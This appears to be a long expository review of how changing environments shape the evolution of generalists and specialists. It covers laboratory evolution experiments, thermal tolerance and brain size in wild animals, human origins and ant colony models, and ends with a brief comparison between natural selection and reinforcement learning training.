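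Petak and colleagues say that their results might change if reproduction were proportional to fitness instead of limited to the top 100 individuals. Small fitness advantages would then have less effect, as they do in Whitlock's argument. Giving each target its own set of genes would test that argument more directly, because harmful mutations could build up in one set while the population evolved toward the other target.

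## What evolution experiments have found

Microbes, worms and flies evolve fast enough for researchers to watch generalists and specialists appear in the laboratory. Changing conditions often, but not always, produce populations that cope with more than one environment. It is less clear whether those populations lose anything in exchange, partly because experimenters measure the loss in different ways.

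### The standard design

In an early experiment from 1997, Xavier Reboud and Graham Bell studied *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that photosynthesises in the light and can live on organic food in the dark. They kept some populations in the light and others in the dark, and moved a third group between the two. The populations that alternated became generalists.

In most later experiments, researchers start replicate populations from the same ancestor and let some evolve in each constant environment and others in a changing one. They then test every population in every environment. Replicates matter because useful mutations arise by chance, so a single population could become a generalist through luck.

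Researchers need to test every population in every environment because some adaptation is unrelated to the differences between environments. In *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast*, researchers grew descendants of a strain from oak bark in liquid, each line on a single carbon source. The yeast improved quickly regardless of which food it received, because the liquid medium and the culture plates were also new to it. If the researchers had tested each line only on its own food, they could have mistaken this general improvement for specialisation. An earlier experiment with bacteria on 95 foods had given the same result.

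Rees Kassen reviewed experiments of this kind in 2002. Usually, constant environments produced specialists and variable ones produced generalists, although some populations adapted to constant conditions but not to variable ones.

### Yeast in salt and copper

Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, used enough replicates to see rare outcomes as well as common ones. They started with 112 strains of brewer's yeast that differed only in a barcode, a short stretch of DNA that identifies a strain's descendants. They set up 224 populations with two strains each, for a total of 448 lineages.

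The experiment had 14 treatments, seven with salt and seven with copper. Doses are given as percentages of the amount that kills the ancestor. Some populations lived at a constant 0, 40 or 80 percent. Others alternated daily between 0 and 40, 20 and 60, 40 and 80, or 0 and 80 percent. Each day, the researchers moved a thousandth of every culture into fresh medium, where the yeast doubled about ten times. The alternating populations therefore changed dose about every ten generations, and the 50-day experiment lasted about 500 generations.

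To measure fitness, the researchers mixed the lineages with a reference strain, let them all compete for 20 generations, and counted barcodes before and after. A lineage's growth advantage per generation is

m = [ln(C₄₈ / C₀) − ln(R₄₈ / R₀)] / 20

where C is the lineage's barcode count, R is the reference strain's count, and the subscripts are hours. They converted m to a growth factor by taking its exponential, and compared each lineage with its own ancestor. For a single lineage, they could reliably detect a change of about 2.2 percent per generation. Over 20 generations, a change of that size makes a lineage about one and a half times as common, relative to the reference, as it would otherwise have been.

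The yeast from constant environments showed a trade-off in salt. Lineages that adapted to clean medium became less fit at 80 percent salt, and lineages that adapted to 80 percent salt became less fit in clean medium. By contrast, adapting to clean medium often made yeast fitter at 80 percent copper, and adapting to 80 percent copper had no clear effect on fitness in clean medium.

Fasanello and colleagues then plotted each lineage's change in fitness in clean medium against its change in 80 percent salt. They drew a straight line, which they call the no-cost line, between the average for yeast from constant clean medium and the average for yeast from constant 80 percent salt. They define a lineage from a changing environment as having a cost of breadth if it falls below this line. The average for every changing treatment fell significantly below the line, except for yeast that alternated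 between 40 and 80 percent salt.

Individual lineages varied much more than the averages suggest. In the table, lineages within 2.2 percentage points of the line count as on it.

| Position of lineages from changing environments | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line | 58 (55%) | 46 (52%) |
| On the line | 30 (29%) | 34 (39%) |
| Above the line | 17 (16%) | 8 (9%) |
| Total | 105 | 88 |

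(The paper prints 82 percent for the 46 copper lineages below the line, but 46 of 88 is 52 percent.)

For each chemical, 128 lineages started in changing environments, but the table omits 23 salt lineages and 40 copper lineages because the researchers discarded measurements with too few barcode reads. Since two lineages shared each population, many of the missing ones had probably lost to their partners. If so, the counts make the lineages look somewhat better than they were.

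### What the no-cost line measures

On Levins' graph, the line between two specialists represents mixtures of them. The no-cost line is the same line, drawn through what the yeast had achieved after 500 generations. It doesn't mark the limit of what yeast could achieve, which nobody has measured here.

An invented example shows what a lineage's position means. The last column gives each lineage's growth factor per generation, relative to the ancestor, when the environment alternates evenly between clean medium and strong stress.

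| Lineage | Change in clean medium | Change under stress | Position | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean specialist | +8% | −4% | End of line | 1.018 |
| Stress specialist | −2% | +10% | End of line | 1.038 |
| Weak generalist | +1% | +1% | Below | 1.010 |
| Good generalist | +5% | +6% | Above | 1.055 |
| Superior generalist | +9% | +11% | Above | 1.100 |

The good generalist is well above the line, yet each specialist beats it in the specialist's own environment, so "no cost" is an imprecise label. Fasanello and colleagues report that some of their generalists did outcompete specialists in the specialists' own environments, but many of the 17 salt lineages and 8 copper lineages above the line could be good generalists that did not.

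The weak generalist loses to both specialists even when conditions alternate. Its fitness is steadier, but that helps little when fitness differs by only a few percent. Fluctuations lower the two specialists' fitness by less than 0.2 percent per generation. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that the reduced performance of most of their generalists is a form of bet-hedging. That seems doubtful if the real differences were also this small, because a lineage below the line would usually have gained more by specialising.

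Slower adaptation is a better explanation, and Fasanello and colleagues also consider it likely. The copper results support it, because the generalists fell below the line even though adapting to one condition did no harm in the other. Yeast that alternated between 0 and 80 percent spent only about 250 generations in each condition, while the specialists spent all 500 in one. The generalists might have caught up with more time, but measurements taken only at the end can't show whether a lineage was still improving.

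Differences in exposure also complicate the comparison. Only the lineages that alternated between 0 and 80 percent had lived in both conditions that define the line. Yeast that alternated between 0 and 40 percent had never been exposed to 80 percent, which could explain poor performance there. Fasanello and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing these yeast with yeast kept at a constant 0 or 40 percent. The alternating yeast still showed a disadvantage in both chemicals.

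Some generalist lineages lie above the line, but some individual specialists must too, because the line runs through the specialists' averages. A fair measure of how unusual the best generalists were would be the share of specialists that lie equally far above it.

Fasanello and colleagues suggest that changing conditions may help yeast evolve combinations of traits that are hard to reach in a constant environment, by smoothing out peaks and valleys in the fitness landscape. Sachdeva and colleagues' simulated antibodies evolved into generalists in a similar way. For the yeast, this is still a guess, because the researchers sequenced the barcodes but not the mutations behind the gains. A lineage could also rise above the line through a lucky mutation that helps yeast grow in the shared medium, with or without stress.

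### Flies that improved at every temperature

In *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations*, Condon, Cooper and colleagues (2014) let 20 populations of fruit flies evolve for three years at temperatures that stayed constant, varied over time or varied in space. They then raised flies from each population at two temperatures and counted the eggs that females laid at eight temperatures.

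The researchers expected constant temperatures to produce specialist flies, and variation over time or space to produce generalists. Only variation over time had the expected effect. Flies from populations that evolved under it laid more eggs than the others at every temperature.

Lynch and Gabriel's model makes it less surprising that variation in space did not produce generalists, because in the model such variation favours narrow tolerance. But the model also predicts specialists at constant temperatures, and none evolved. The generalists' whole curve rose, instead of becoming wider with a lower peak, as if they had acquired a kind of mutation that Lynch and Gabriel left out of their model, which raises fitness by the same factor at every temperature. Egg-laying is only one part of fitness, though, so the flies' survival may have fallen.

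In viruses, the result depended on the virus species. In *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity*, Greenrod, Cazares and colleagues (2026) let two viruses that infect the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolve under three temperature regimes. For each virus, they kept six populations at 37°C, kept six at 42°C, and switched six between the two temperatures daily for 15 days.

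One virus, φ14–1, initially grew poorly at 42°C. Populations that evolved at changing temperatures reached densities at 42°C about 400 times higher than populations that evolved at constant 37°C, but about 300 times lower than those that evolved at constant 42°C. They were thus typical intermediate generalists, at least at the higher temperature. At 37°C the populations didn't differ, but they may already have reached their maximum density when the researchers measured them. The other virus, φLUZ19, already grew well at both temperatures, and its populations from changing temperatures matched the specialists at each.

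The outcome changed again when the two viruses competed for the same bacteria. Competition sped up φ14–1's adaptation to changing temperatures and held back φLUZ19's. With a competitor present, φLUZ19 produced about 500 times fewer offspring over the experiment, while φ14–1 produced only about four or five times fewer. That gave φLUZ19 far fewer chances of a useful mutation, which may explain part of the difference. Testing a species alone could therefore give the wrong idea of how easily it becomes a generalist in a community.

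### Regular against random change

In theory, the regularity of change can matter as much as its size. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*. They moved 24 populations of *E. coli* between 15°C and 43°C, close to the extremes at which the bacterium can live. They switched the temperature slowly for eight populations, fast for eight, and at random for eight. Half the populations in each group came from one founding strain and half from another.

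At the end, the researchers took one clone from each population and compared its growth with its founder's. They called a clone a generalist if it grew significantly faster at both temperatures and a specialist if it did so at only one. Generalists were more common under regular switching, though the evidence is borderline (P = 0.054). According to the abstract, random switching favoured specialists, but the number of specialists didn't differ significantly between the regimes (P = 0.67).

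The regular and random regimes also differed in how much growth they required. In the regular regimes, the temperature changed when the culture reached a set density, so a population had to grow at both temperatures to keep going. Under random switching, it only had to survive until the next change. The generalists may have evolved because they had to grow at both temperatures, whether or not the switches were predictable.

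Lambros and colleagues kept no populations at a constant 15°C or 43°C, arguing that such populations can only specialise. But without them for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the generalists performed worse at either temperature than specialists would have. A clone that improved a little at both temperatures counts as a generalist even if a true specialist would have easily beaten it at either.

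The experiment suggests that one organism can improve at opposite extremes by repairing a problem common to both, without a separate adaptation to each. Heat and cold both disrupt a cell's proteins. In four populations, all under regular switching, the bacteria had mutations that probably increased production of GroEL, a protein that helps others fold and matters at high and low temperatures. When the researchers tested the clones' responses to many foods and chemicals, more of the generalists' responses had moved back toward the founder's normal pattern at 37°C.

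Two of the slow-switching clones seem to have adapted to the cycle itself. At 15°C, they grew worse than their founders if they had already been living at that temperature, but as well or better if they had just come from 43°C. They would have looked poorly adapted to the cold if they had been tested only after living at 15°C.

Random change had a different effect in yeast. In *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution*, Boyer, Hérissant and Sherlock (2021) switched yeast between two media, one with glucose and the antifungal drug fluconazole, and the other with ethanol and glycerol but no drug. They varied the length and order of the periods in each medium over 192 generations. Random switching tended to select for generalists, while strong selection without switching produced specialists.

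Their measurements also show that tests in constant conditions can miss trade-offs. When evolved clones grew for 40 straight generations in each medium, fitness in one had no particular relationship to fitness in the other. When the clones alternated between eight generations in the drug and 24 without it, fitness in one medium was clearly negatively related to fitness in the other. Many clones did badly during the short spells in the drug. Boyer and colleagues suspect that switching media caused this, perhaps by changing how long cells took to start growing again.

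Comparing lineages with the no-cost line can't reveal such an effect, because the yeast in salt and copper grew in only one condition during each test. A lineage on the line might still fall behind whenever conditions change, and one below it might recover quickly. *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments* describes yeast strains that resume growth quickly after a change of food and have similar fitness across environments. It attributes the scarcity of such generalists in experiments to selection for fast growth on a particular food, which was usually stronger than selection for fast switching.

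In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) compared regular and random temperature change in fruit flies at Oxford, using the same temperatures in both to make the comparison cleaner. Three populations lived at a constant 27°C. Three went through a daily cycle that rose from 21°C to 33°C and fell again in eight three-hour steps. The last three went through the same eight steps in a random order that changed every week.

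After 4, 7 and 10 generations, the researchers tested the flies at five temperatures from 23°C to 31°C. They tested some directly and others after two generations at 27°C, which should remove most effects of the parents' environment and leave genetic differences.

When the researchers tested flies directly, those from the random regime had a death rate about 21 percent higher than those from constant 27°C, while those from the regular cycle did not differ significantly. When the flies were tested after two generations at 27°C, those from the regular cycle had developed a survival advantage. In the published model, their death rate was about 14 percent higher than that of flies from constant 27°C at generation 4, but about 24 percent lower by generation 10. Flies from the random regime no longer differed in survival but laid about 25 percent fewer eggs.

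Neither regime produced flies with a broader tolerance. The populations differed in average survival or egg-laying, but the shape of their response to temperature stayed the same. Vinton and colleagues describe a survival advantage at high temperatures, but in the model they chose, the advantage is equal at all five temperatures.

The random regime was harsher as well as less predictable. In the regular cycle the temperature never changed by more than 3 degrees at a time, while in the random regime it could jump from 21°C to 33°C in one step. These jumps might explain the lower egg production. The random order also repeated every day for a week, so it was partly regular. Each regime had only three populations, so chance differences between them could have had a large influence on the results, although the researchers found no significant differences between populations within a regime.

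### When trade-offs appear

In 2017, Bono and colleagues reviewed 40 evolution experiments to find out when adapting to one environment reduces performance in another. Fasanello and colleagues report that, in this review, such trade-offs were less common when environments varied over time than when they varied in space, and less common in short experiments than in long ones.

The effect of duration makes sense if populations start far from the boundary of their fitness set and get close to it only after many generations. While they are far from it, they can still improve in both environments at once. Satterwhite and Cooper's *E. coli* generalists fit this pattern, since they fell behind specialists only later in the experiment.

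If generalists only adapt more slowly, though, they should catch up as the specialists run out of useful mutations. An experiment could help to tell the two explanations apart by measuring the distance from the no-cost line at, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 generations. The distance would suggest slow adaptation if it shrank over time and a trade-off if it grew.

An experiment on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* found no added disadvantage to adapting to two environments rather than one. Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, exposed worms to uranium, to salt, or to the two in alternate generations. At first, each pollutant reduced fertility by about 60 percent. After 18 generations, the researchers moved worms from every regime into each pollutant and kept them there for three generations before measuring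 them. Worms from the alternating regime were at least as fit in each pollutant as worms that had been exposed to that pollutant constantly.

The worms did show other trade-offs. All the populations that had adapted to pollution did worse than the control worms in a clean environment. Worms adapted to salt also did worse in uranium than those adapted to uranium, but worms adapted to uranium did as well in salt as those adapted to salt. So a trade-off between two environments can exist in only one direction.

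The starting populations may explain why the worm results differed from the yeast results. The worms descended from a mixture of 16 wild strains and about 30 percent were males, so they began with a lot of genetic variation and could combine useful genes by mating. The yeast lineages started out genetically identical and reproduced asexually, so they depended on new mutations. In Draghi's simulations, too, generalists survived much more often when genes could recombine. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right, but running the same experiment with and without sex could test it.

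Alternation can also fail to produce generalists. In *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist*, researchers alternated plant-eating mites between wheat, on which they do well, and brome grass, on which they can't sustain themselves. The mites died out without becoming generalists, though they lasted longer than mites that lived only on brome. The same paper lists other experiments in which populations in changing environments diversified, outperformed specialists everywhere, or showed no sign of adapting. Alternation can favour a generalist only if the population survives long enough for one to appear, and in Sachdeva and colleagues' simulations, very fast switching drove antibodies extinct.

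### Short experiments and few environments

These experiments expose organisms to change on very different timescales, so they test different parts of the theory.

| Experiment | How often conditions changed | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Vinton and colleagues, flies | 112 times per generation | 11 generations |
| Dutilleul and colleagues, worms | Every generation | 22 generations |
| Fasanello and colleagues, yeast | Every 10 generations | 500 generations |
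| Boyer and colleagues, yeast, regular switching | Every 8 to 144 generations | 192 generations |

Each fly in Vinton and colleagues' experiment lived through every temperature many times, so the variation was fine-grained. The worms and yeast faced coarse-grained variation. In Boyer and colleagues' slowest regime, populations spent 144 generations in one medium and 48 in the other, with only one change between them.

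Eleven generations are probably too few to show how broad a fly's tolerance would eventually become. *Adaptation to pH stress by Vibrio fischeri can affect its symbiosis* describes a longer experiment, in which bacteria evolved for 2,000 generations in acid, in alkali, or in alternation between the two. All three groups became fitter than their ancestors in the stressful conditions they had lived in. Lenski's experiment has run much longer, and its bacteria were still losing unused abilities after tens of thousands of generations.

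Comparing evolved populations with their ancestor can also make generalists look more common, because any adaptation to the shared laboratory medium looks like an improvement in every environment. Lambros and colleagues tried to avoid this by first letting their bacteria adapt to the medium for a month at 37°C. Both founding populations then grew faster at 43°C, and one also grew faster at 15°C, before they had evolved at either temperature. The yeast, worm and virus experiments compared populations from changing environments with populations from constant ones, which removes most of this problem because both groups have had time to adapt to the medium.

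In most of these experiments, generalists and specialists never competed in the changing environment. The researchers measured each type's performance separately, or in a brief test under constant conditions, and had to infer which would win. Fasanello and colleagues' calculations, for example, assume that a lineage's fitness doesn't depend on which others are in the mixture, but Greenrod and colleagues' experiment with viruses showed that competitors can change how a population adapts. Boyer and colleagues did run a direct competition, pooling clones from all their regimes and growing them together through five cycles of switching between the two media.

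Most of the experiments also used just two conditions and exposed populations to both repeatedly. Doing well in both shows that a population can adapt to familiar conditions, but not that it can cope with new ones. The yeast that alternated between 20 and 60 percent of the lethal dose provides a small test of whether it can, because the researchers measured it at 0 and 80 percent, both outside the range it had experienced. On average, it fell below the no-cost line with both chemicals.

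## Evidence from wild species and the fossil record

Wild species have had far longer to adapt than any laboratory population. Comparing them can show whether species from more variable places have broader tolerances, diets or abilities. But these species were not randomly assigned to their environments, and variable places often differ from stable ones in other ways.

### Mountain passes in the tropics

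In 1967, the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that mountain passes are "higher" in the tropics, meaning that they are harder for animals to cross. *Janzen's Hypothesis Meets the Bogert Effect* explains that temperatures at each site on a tropical mountain change little over the year, so the temperature ranges of low and high sites overlap very little. On temperate mountains, temperatures vary more between seasons, so these ranges overlap more.

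Janzen expected tropical animals to tolerate a narrower range of temperatures than temperate animals, and therefore to cross mountains less. For example, if the foot of a tropical mountain ranges from 24°C to 30°C over the year and the pass from 8°C to 14°C, an animal from the foot has never experienced the temperatures at the pass. An animal from the foot of a temperate mountain would already have experienced most of them if temperatures ranged from −5°C to 28°C at the foot and from −15°C to 15°C at the pass.

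Biologists usually test the prediction about tolerance by measuring an animal's thermal tolerance breadth, the difference between the highest and lowest temperatures at which it can still function. The climate variability hypothesis, described in *Beyond Janzen's Hypothesis*, predicts that this breadth is larger where temperatures vary more. *Microclimate buffering and thermal tolerance across elevations in a tropical butterfly* cites studies of insects that fit this prediction, finding broader tolerance in temperate zones than in the tropics.

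Species at high latitudes tolerate a wider range of temperatures, which is the direction Lynch and Gabriel's theory of tolerance predicts, but high latitudes are colder as well as more variable. *Beyond Janzen's Hypothesis* also describes a "heat-invariant" hypothesis, in which the upper limit of tolerance hardly changes between thermal environments. If that is right, most of the extra breadth comes from tolerating cold, and cold winters alone could explain it. Comparing places with equally cold winters but different summers would help separate the two explanations, because only the climate variability hypothesis predicts narrower tolerance where summers are cool.

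The evidence on movement is mixed. Polato and others found less gene flow between elevations in tropical stream insects than in temperate ones. But *Panmixia across elevation in thermally sensitive Andean dung beetles* reports that these beetles interbreed across elevations despite their sensitivity to temperature, possibly because they travel well. The paper also argues that Polato's team didn't separate the effect of temperature differences from that of distance. *Microevolutionary dynamics show tropical valleys are deeper for montane birds* adds that much of the support for Janzen's hypothesis comes from comparing distant regions, such as the Andes and the Rockies, and very different kinds of animals.

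### Large ranges and disturbed habitats

Species with broad niches tend to be widespread. In 2013, Rachel Slatyer and two colleagues combined 64 studies of this relationship. On a scale close to that of a correlation coefficient, they found effect sizes of 0.49 for tolerance of physical conditions, 0.45 for the variety of habitats used and 0.28 for the variety of foods eaten.

A broad tolerance may allow a species to spread, but a species that has spread for some other reason will also turn up in more habitats. Sometimes generalism is measured in nearly the same way as geographic range. *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, 2017) measured a bird's habitat generalism by counting the ecologically distinct regions of North America in which surveys had recorded it, so a widespread bird is a generalist almost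 by definition.

Specialists tend to do worse in disturbed habitats. In 2008, Vincent Devictor and colleagues reported that specialist birds in France were less common where the landscape was more disturbed and fragmented. Such a difference can arise within a few years, without any evolution.

Suppose a region has 50 broadly tolerant species and 50 narrowly tolerant ones, and a long drought wipes out 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. That leaves 40 broadly tolerant species and 10 narrowly tolerant ones, so the broadly tolerant share rises from 50 to 80 percent even though no species has become more tolerant. A biologist who surveyed the region only after the drought could easily mistake this selective extinction for adaptation within species.

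### Birds with large brains

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that large brains evolved because they help animals change their behaviour when conditions change, which is a form of plasticity. Much of the evidence comes from birds.

Larger birds have larger brains, so researchers compare each species' brain mass with the mass expected for its body size. In Fristoe and colleagues' data on 2,062 species, doubling body mass raises expected brain mass by about half. The difference between actual and expected brain mass is called relative brain size. It is only a rough indicator of cognitive ability, though it is associated with innovative behaviour.

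In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) measured the skulls of 4,744 birds from 1,217 species and used satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied across each species' range. Among birds that don't migrate, brains were larger relative to body size where plant growth varied more between seasons or years and where snow lay longer.

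The effect was small overall, though. Their model accounted for over 87 percent of the variation in absolute brain size, mostly through body size. Environmental variation accounted for only 4 percent, but this rose to 19 percent in woodpeckers and their relatives and 44 percent in owls.

Cold and variability are hard to separate here too, because seasonal change, snow and variation between years mostly increase together. But Sayol and colleagues identified a second pattern, mainly of variation between years at low latitudes, such as occasional droughts. Brains were relatively larger there as well, so winter is probably not the whole explanation.

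Fristoe and colleagues tested whether large brains help birds cope with variable environments. They estimated how much the populations of 126 species fluctuated from year to year, using the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers count birds along fixed routes. Species with small brains had less stable populations in more variable environments, while those with large brains had relatively stable populations everywhere. The analysis accounted for lifespan, migration and several other traits, and the whole model explained 22 percent of the variation in stability.

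Crowding can also make populations fluctuate. When the researchers allowed for this, they could use only the 27 species whose numbers showed no long-term trend. The result was statistically significant on their best single family tree (P = 0.04) but borderline when they averaged over 1,000 possible trees (P = 0.06).

### Which came first

Even if large brains help birds cope with variable habitats, they may have evolved elsewhere. Fristoe and colleagues investigated this using a family tree of 1,288 non-migratory species. They classified each species as having a large or smaller brain and a variable or stable habitat, then estimated how often lineages had switched from one combination to another.

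Bird lineages living in variable habitats did not evolve large brains more often than those in stable habitats, whichever cut-offs the researchers used. This is evidence against the idea that variable habitats drove the evolution of large brains. But lineages that already had large brains were more likely to move from stable habitats into variable ones, except under the strictest cut-offs. Parrots, hornbills and bowerbirds evolved large brains without any apparent history in harsh or variable climates. The climate may also have become more variable around birds that stayed where they were, with large-brained lineages more likely to survive.

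Sayol and colleagues' own reconstruction fits the opposite order, in which birds evolved larger brains after moving from the tropics to temperate regions, but they acknowledge that the ancestors may already have had large brains. Fristoe and colleagues tested the order of events more directly, but they had to divide continuous traits into two categories. Both studies infer the habitats of extinct ancestors from those of living species.

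Animals that people have moved to new places give more direct evidence about colonisation. *Smart Moves* reports that introduced amphibians and reptiles with larger brains for their body size established populations more often in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food was too scarce to support large brains. These results suggest that large brains can help animals settle in new places, but they don't show why large brains evolved.

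Parrots also show that "variable" can mean different things. They live in fairly stable climates, but many depend on fruit that ripens at different times and places. Counting this as environmental variability would make parrots fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis, but Fristoe and colleagues warn that remembering where fruit grows may require different abilities from coping with an unexpected cold spell.

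### Small brains in the same winters

In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) divided the world into six climate zones and compared relative brain sizes among 1,280 non-migratory bird species. In most zones, medium-sized brains were the most common. In the coldest and most variable regions, both large and small brains were more common than expected, and medium-sized ones were almost absent. Grouse, for example, live through northern winters with some of the smallest brains of any birds for their size.

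To test whether chance could explain the split, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of species for each zone from their worldwide sample. Such a split hardly ever appeared in these sets. It also did not appear among 623 migratory species, many of which leave before winter.

The small-brained birds in these regions eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but can only be digested with a large gut. They also have large bodies and lay many eggs. Large-brained birds eat richer food and often rely on flexible behavior to get it, such as hiding food in autumn to eat later. Fristoe and Botero propose that brains and guts compete for energy, and that a medium-sized brain therefore gives a bird too little flexibility while leaving too little energy for the traits that small-brained birds rely on.

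The worldwide data support some of these trade-offs. In the researchers' fitted lines, when relative brain size doubles, the 90th percentile across species falls by about 5 for eggs laid per year and by about 7 percentage points for the share of fibrous plants in the diet. The egg data cover only 272 species, and the diet result was no longer significant when the researchers calculated relative brain size another way (P = 0.06).

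The random draws also treat species as independent, although related species often inherit similar brains. If most of the small-brained species are grouse and their relatives, the small-brained strategy may have evolved only a few times. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) reports that, across 1,886 species, birds whose chicks hatch well developed had smaller brains than those whose chicks hatch helpless. Grouse chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so their small brains may also partly reflect how they develop, regardless of climate.

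Grouse also show that a specialist can live in a variable place if the thing it specialises in doesn't vary. The temperature may change by 50 degrees over the year, but spruces keep their needles through the winter. Fristoe and Botero think that the small-brained birds' traits probably existed in the tropics before the birds reached cold regions or their surroundings cooled. If so, both kinds of bird survived in cold, variable places with traits that had evolved under other conditions.

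### Variability and human origins

In the 1990s, the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed variability selection as an explanation of human origins. In his view, large, repeated changes in habitat favoured flexibility, because traits suited to any one habitat failed when it disappeared. Older explanations had instead tied human traits to a particular habitat. The savannah hypothesis, for example, connects walking on two legs with the spread of open country in East Africa.

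Chemical records from deep-sea sediments show that swings in global climate have grown larger over the past few million years. Some of the best-known local evidence comes from Olorgesailie in southern Kenya, where people made large stone handaxes until about 500,000 years ago. By about 320,000 years ago, they were making smaller, more varied tools and getting some of their stone from tens of kilometres away. Over the same period, smaller, less specialised relatives replaced many of the large grazing animals.

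Erosion removed the sediments laid down between those dates, so Potts and his colleagues drilled a core in a nearby basin. In 2020, they reported that water and vegetation there had become more variable after about 400,000 years ago. The core helps fill the gap in the climate record but contains no tools, so it can't show whether people changed their behaviour before or after the climate changed.

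Critics, including Tyler Faith and colleagues in 2021, object to explanations that match the dates of climatic and evolutionary events without showing how the climate affected the resources early humans needed. It is also hard to tell from fossils whether selection changed a population or another population replaced it. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) describes how generalist species would be less likely to die out in dry periods, while specialists would lose their niche. That explains which species survive but not how a flexible species evolves.

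Timing is another problem for variability selection. One of the main cycles between wet and dry climates in East Africa takes about 20,000 years, or 800 human generations of 25 years. Most of the models described earlier predict adaptive tracking when change is that slow. Variability selection therefore requires faster changes within the cycles, or some reason why populations could not adapt to each new habitat in turn. One possibility comes from Sachdeva and colleagues' simulations, in which antibodies evolved into generalists when conditions returned about as fast as useful mutations accumulated. Nobody has shown that these two rates were similar in human evolution.

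### What "adapted to variability" means

Desmond argues in *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity* that calling a trait an adaptation to variability explains very little, because every environment varies. Even a "mountain habitat" is a pattern of changing altitude, vegetation, prey and competitors. An explanation has to specify the pattern, such as the seasonal change that can explain why birds migrate. It has to include how often each condition occurs, how long it lasts, how reliable the cues are, and how badly a specialist does in the wrong conditions.

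Desmond also distinguishes traits selected by a pattern of environmental variation from traits that open up a new resource. Some bark beetles can overcome the defences of living trees by attacking in large numbers. This behaviour may have spread because it gave the beetles access to food that solitary beetles couldn't use, rather than because harsh or patchy conditions selected for it. Large-brained birds that moved into variable habitats may be a similar case.

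Desmond goes further and says that natural selection needn't be involved at first, because beetles that can use living trees no longer share an environment with those that can't. This is less convincing, because if a heritable tendency to attack together lets some beetles leave more offspring than others in the same population, the tendency spreads by natural selection in the usual sense.

### Specialists and generalists in an ant colony

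Ant colonies show how much the pattern of variation can matter. In some species, all the workers are similar in size, while in others they come in two or three distinct sizes suited to different jobs. *Specialism and generalism in social animals in variable environments* (Ito and Higginson, 2025) models a colony with two tasks, such as collecting two kinds of food, to find which mixture of workers leaves the least work undone.

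A worker can specialise fully in either task or fall at one of nine points in between. In the main version of the model, a specialist has an ability of 1 at its own task and 0 at the other, and a complete generalist has about 0.71 at each. Because this trade-off is weak, a solitary animal that needed both tasks equally would do best as a generalist, but a colony can do better by dividing the work. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows how much work different colonies can do per worker.

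| Workers | Work done on each task when both are needed equally | Work done when only one task is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half specialists in each task | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-third of each specialist, one-third generalists | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Two groups of moderate specialists | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| All generalists | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Specialists get the most done when the colony needs both tasks equally, but half of them are useless when it needs only one. When there is plenty of work, the best colony consists of specialists if the need for each task is stable and generalists if it varies greatly. In between, a mixture of specialists and generalists does best in fairly stable environments, and moderate specialists do best in more variable ones. When there is little work, generalists can do it all anyway.

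If the amount of work stays the same but the efficiency of each task varies, specialists can be best even in a highly variable environment, provided the workload is moderate, because a colony can then finish the easy task with half its workers and needs skilled workers for the hard one. If the trade-off is strong or neutral, a colony of specialists is best in every case.

The model assumes that the colony always assigns its workers perfectly and that all its members benefit equally from its success. It also averages the colony's results over all conditions, so a single disastrous season can't wipe the colony out, whereas it could in the bet-hedging models.

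Ito and Higginson suggest that their results could explain why closely related ants have different numbers of worker sizes, and that the many idle workers in some colonies are spare capacity. But they note that field researchers have rarely measured how demand for different tasks varies, or how their efficiency and importance vary, so the data needed to test the model are still missing.

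## Whether training in changing settings produces broad abilities

Ito and Higginson judged each ant colony by its average results over all conditions. Researchers usually train artificial agents to do well on average too. Using an average affects when a generalist beats a specialist.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers often change the task between episodes, which are single runs of the task from start to finish, hoping that the agent will learn to handle many versions of it.

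### Selection and training, term by term

| Natural selection | Training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | Reward | Growth multiplies over generations, while rewards usually add up |
| Population of genotypes | A single policy | A population can keep several types at once |
| Mutation, then selection | Gradient step | Mutations are random, while a gradient step goes in a calculated direction |
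| Plasticity | Learning or memory within an episode | A designer can save what an agent learns and pass it on |

At each gradient step, the training algorithm estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average reward, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise it. This is usually much faster than waiting for useful mutations, but it keeps no alternative versions of the network. A single network trained only on wet years therefore has no equivalent of the few dry specialists that can survive a run of wet years on the wet and dry plain.

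Some training methods nest one loop inside another. In the inner loop, an agent learns a particular task, and the outer loop adjusts the inner one so that the agent learns well across many tasks. In 2020, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compared the inner loop to an organism's development and the outer loop to evolution. They suggested that tasks should change fast enough to make adaptability useful but stay similar enough for some innate behaviour to help too.

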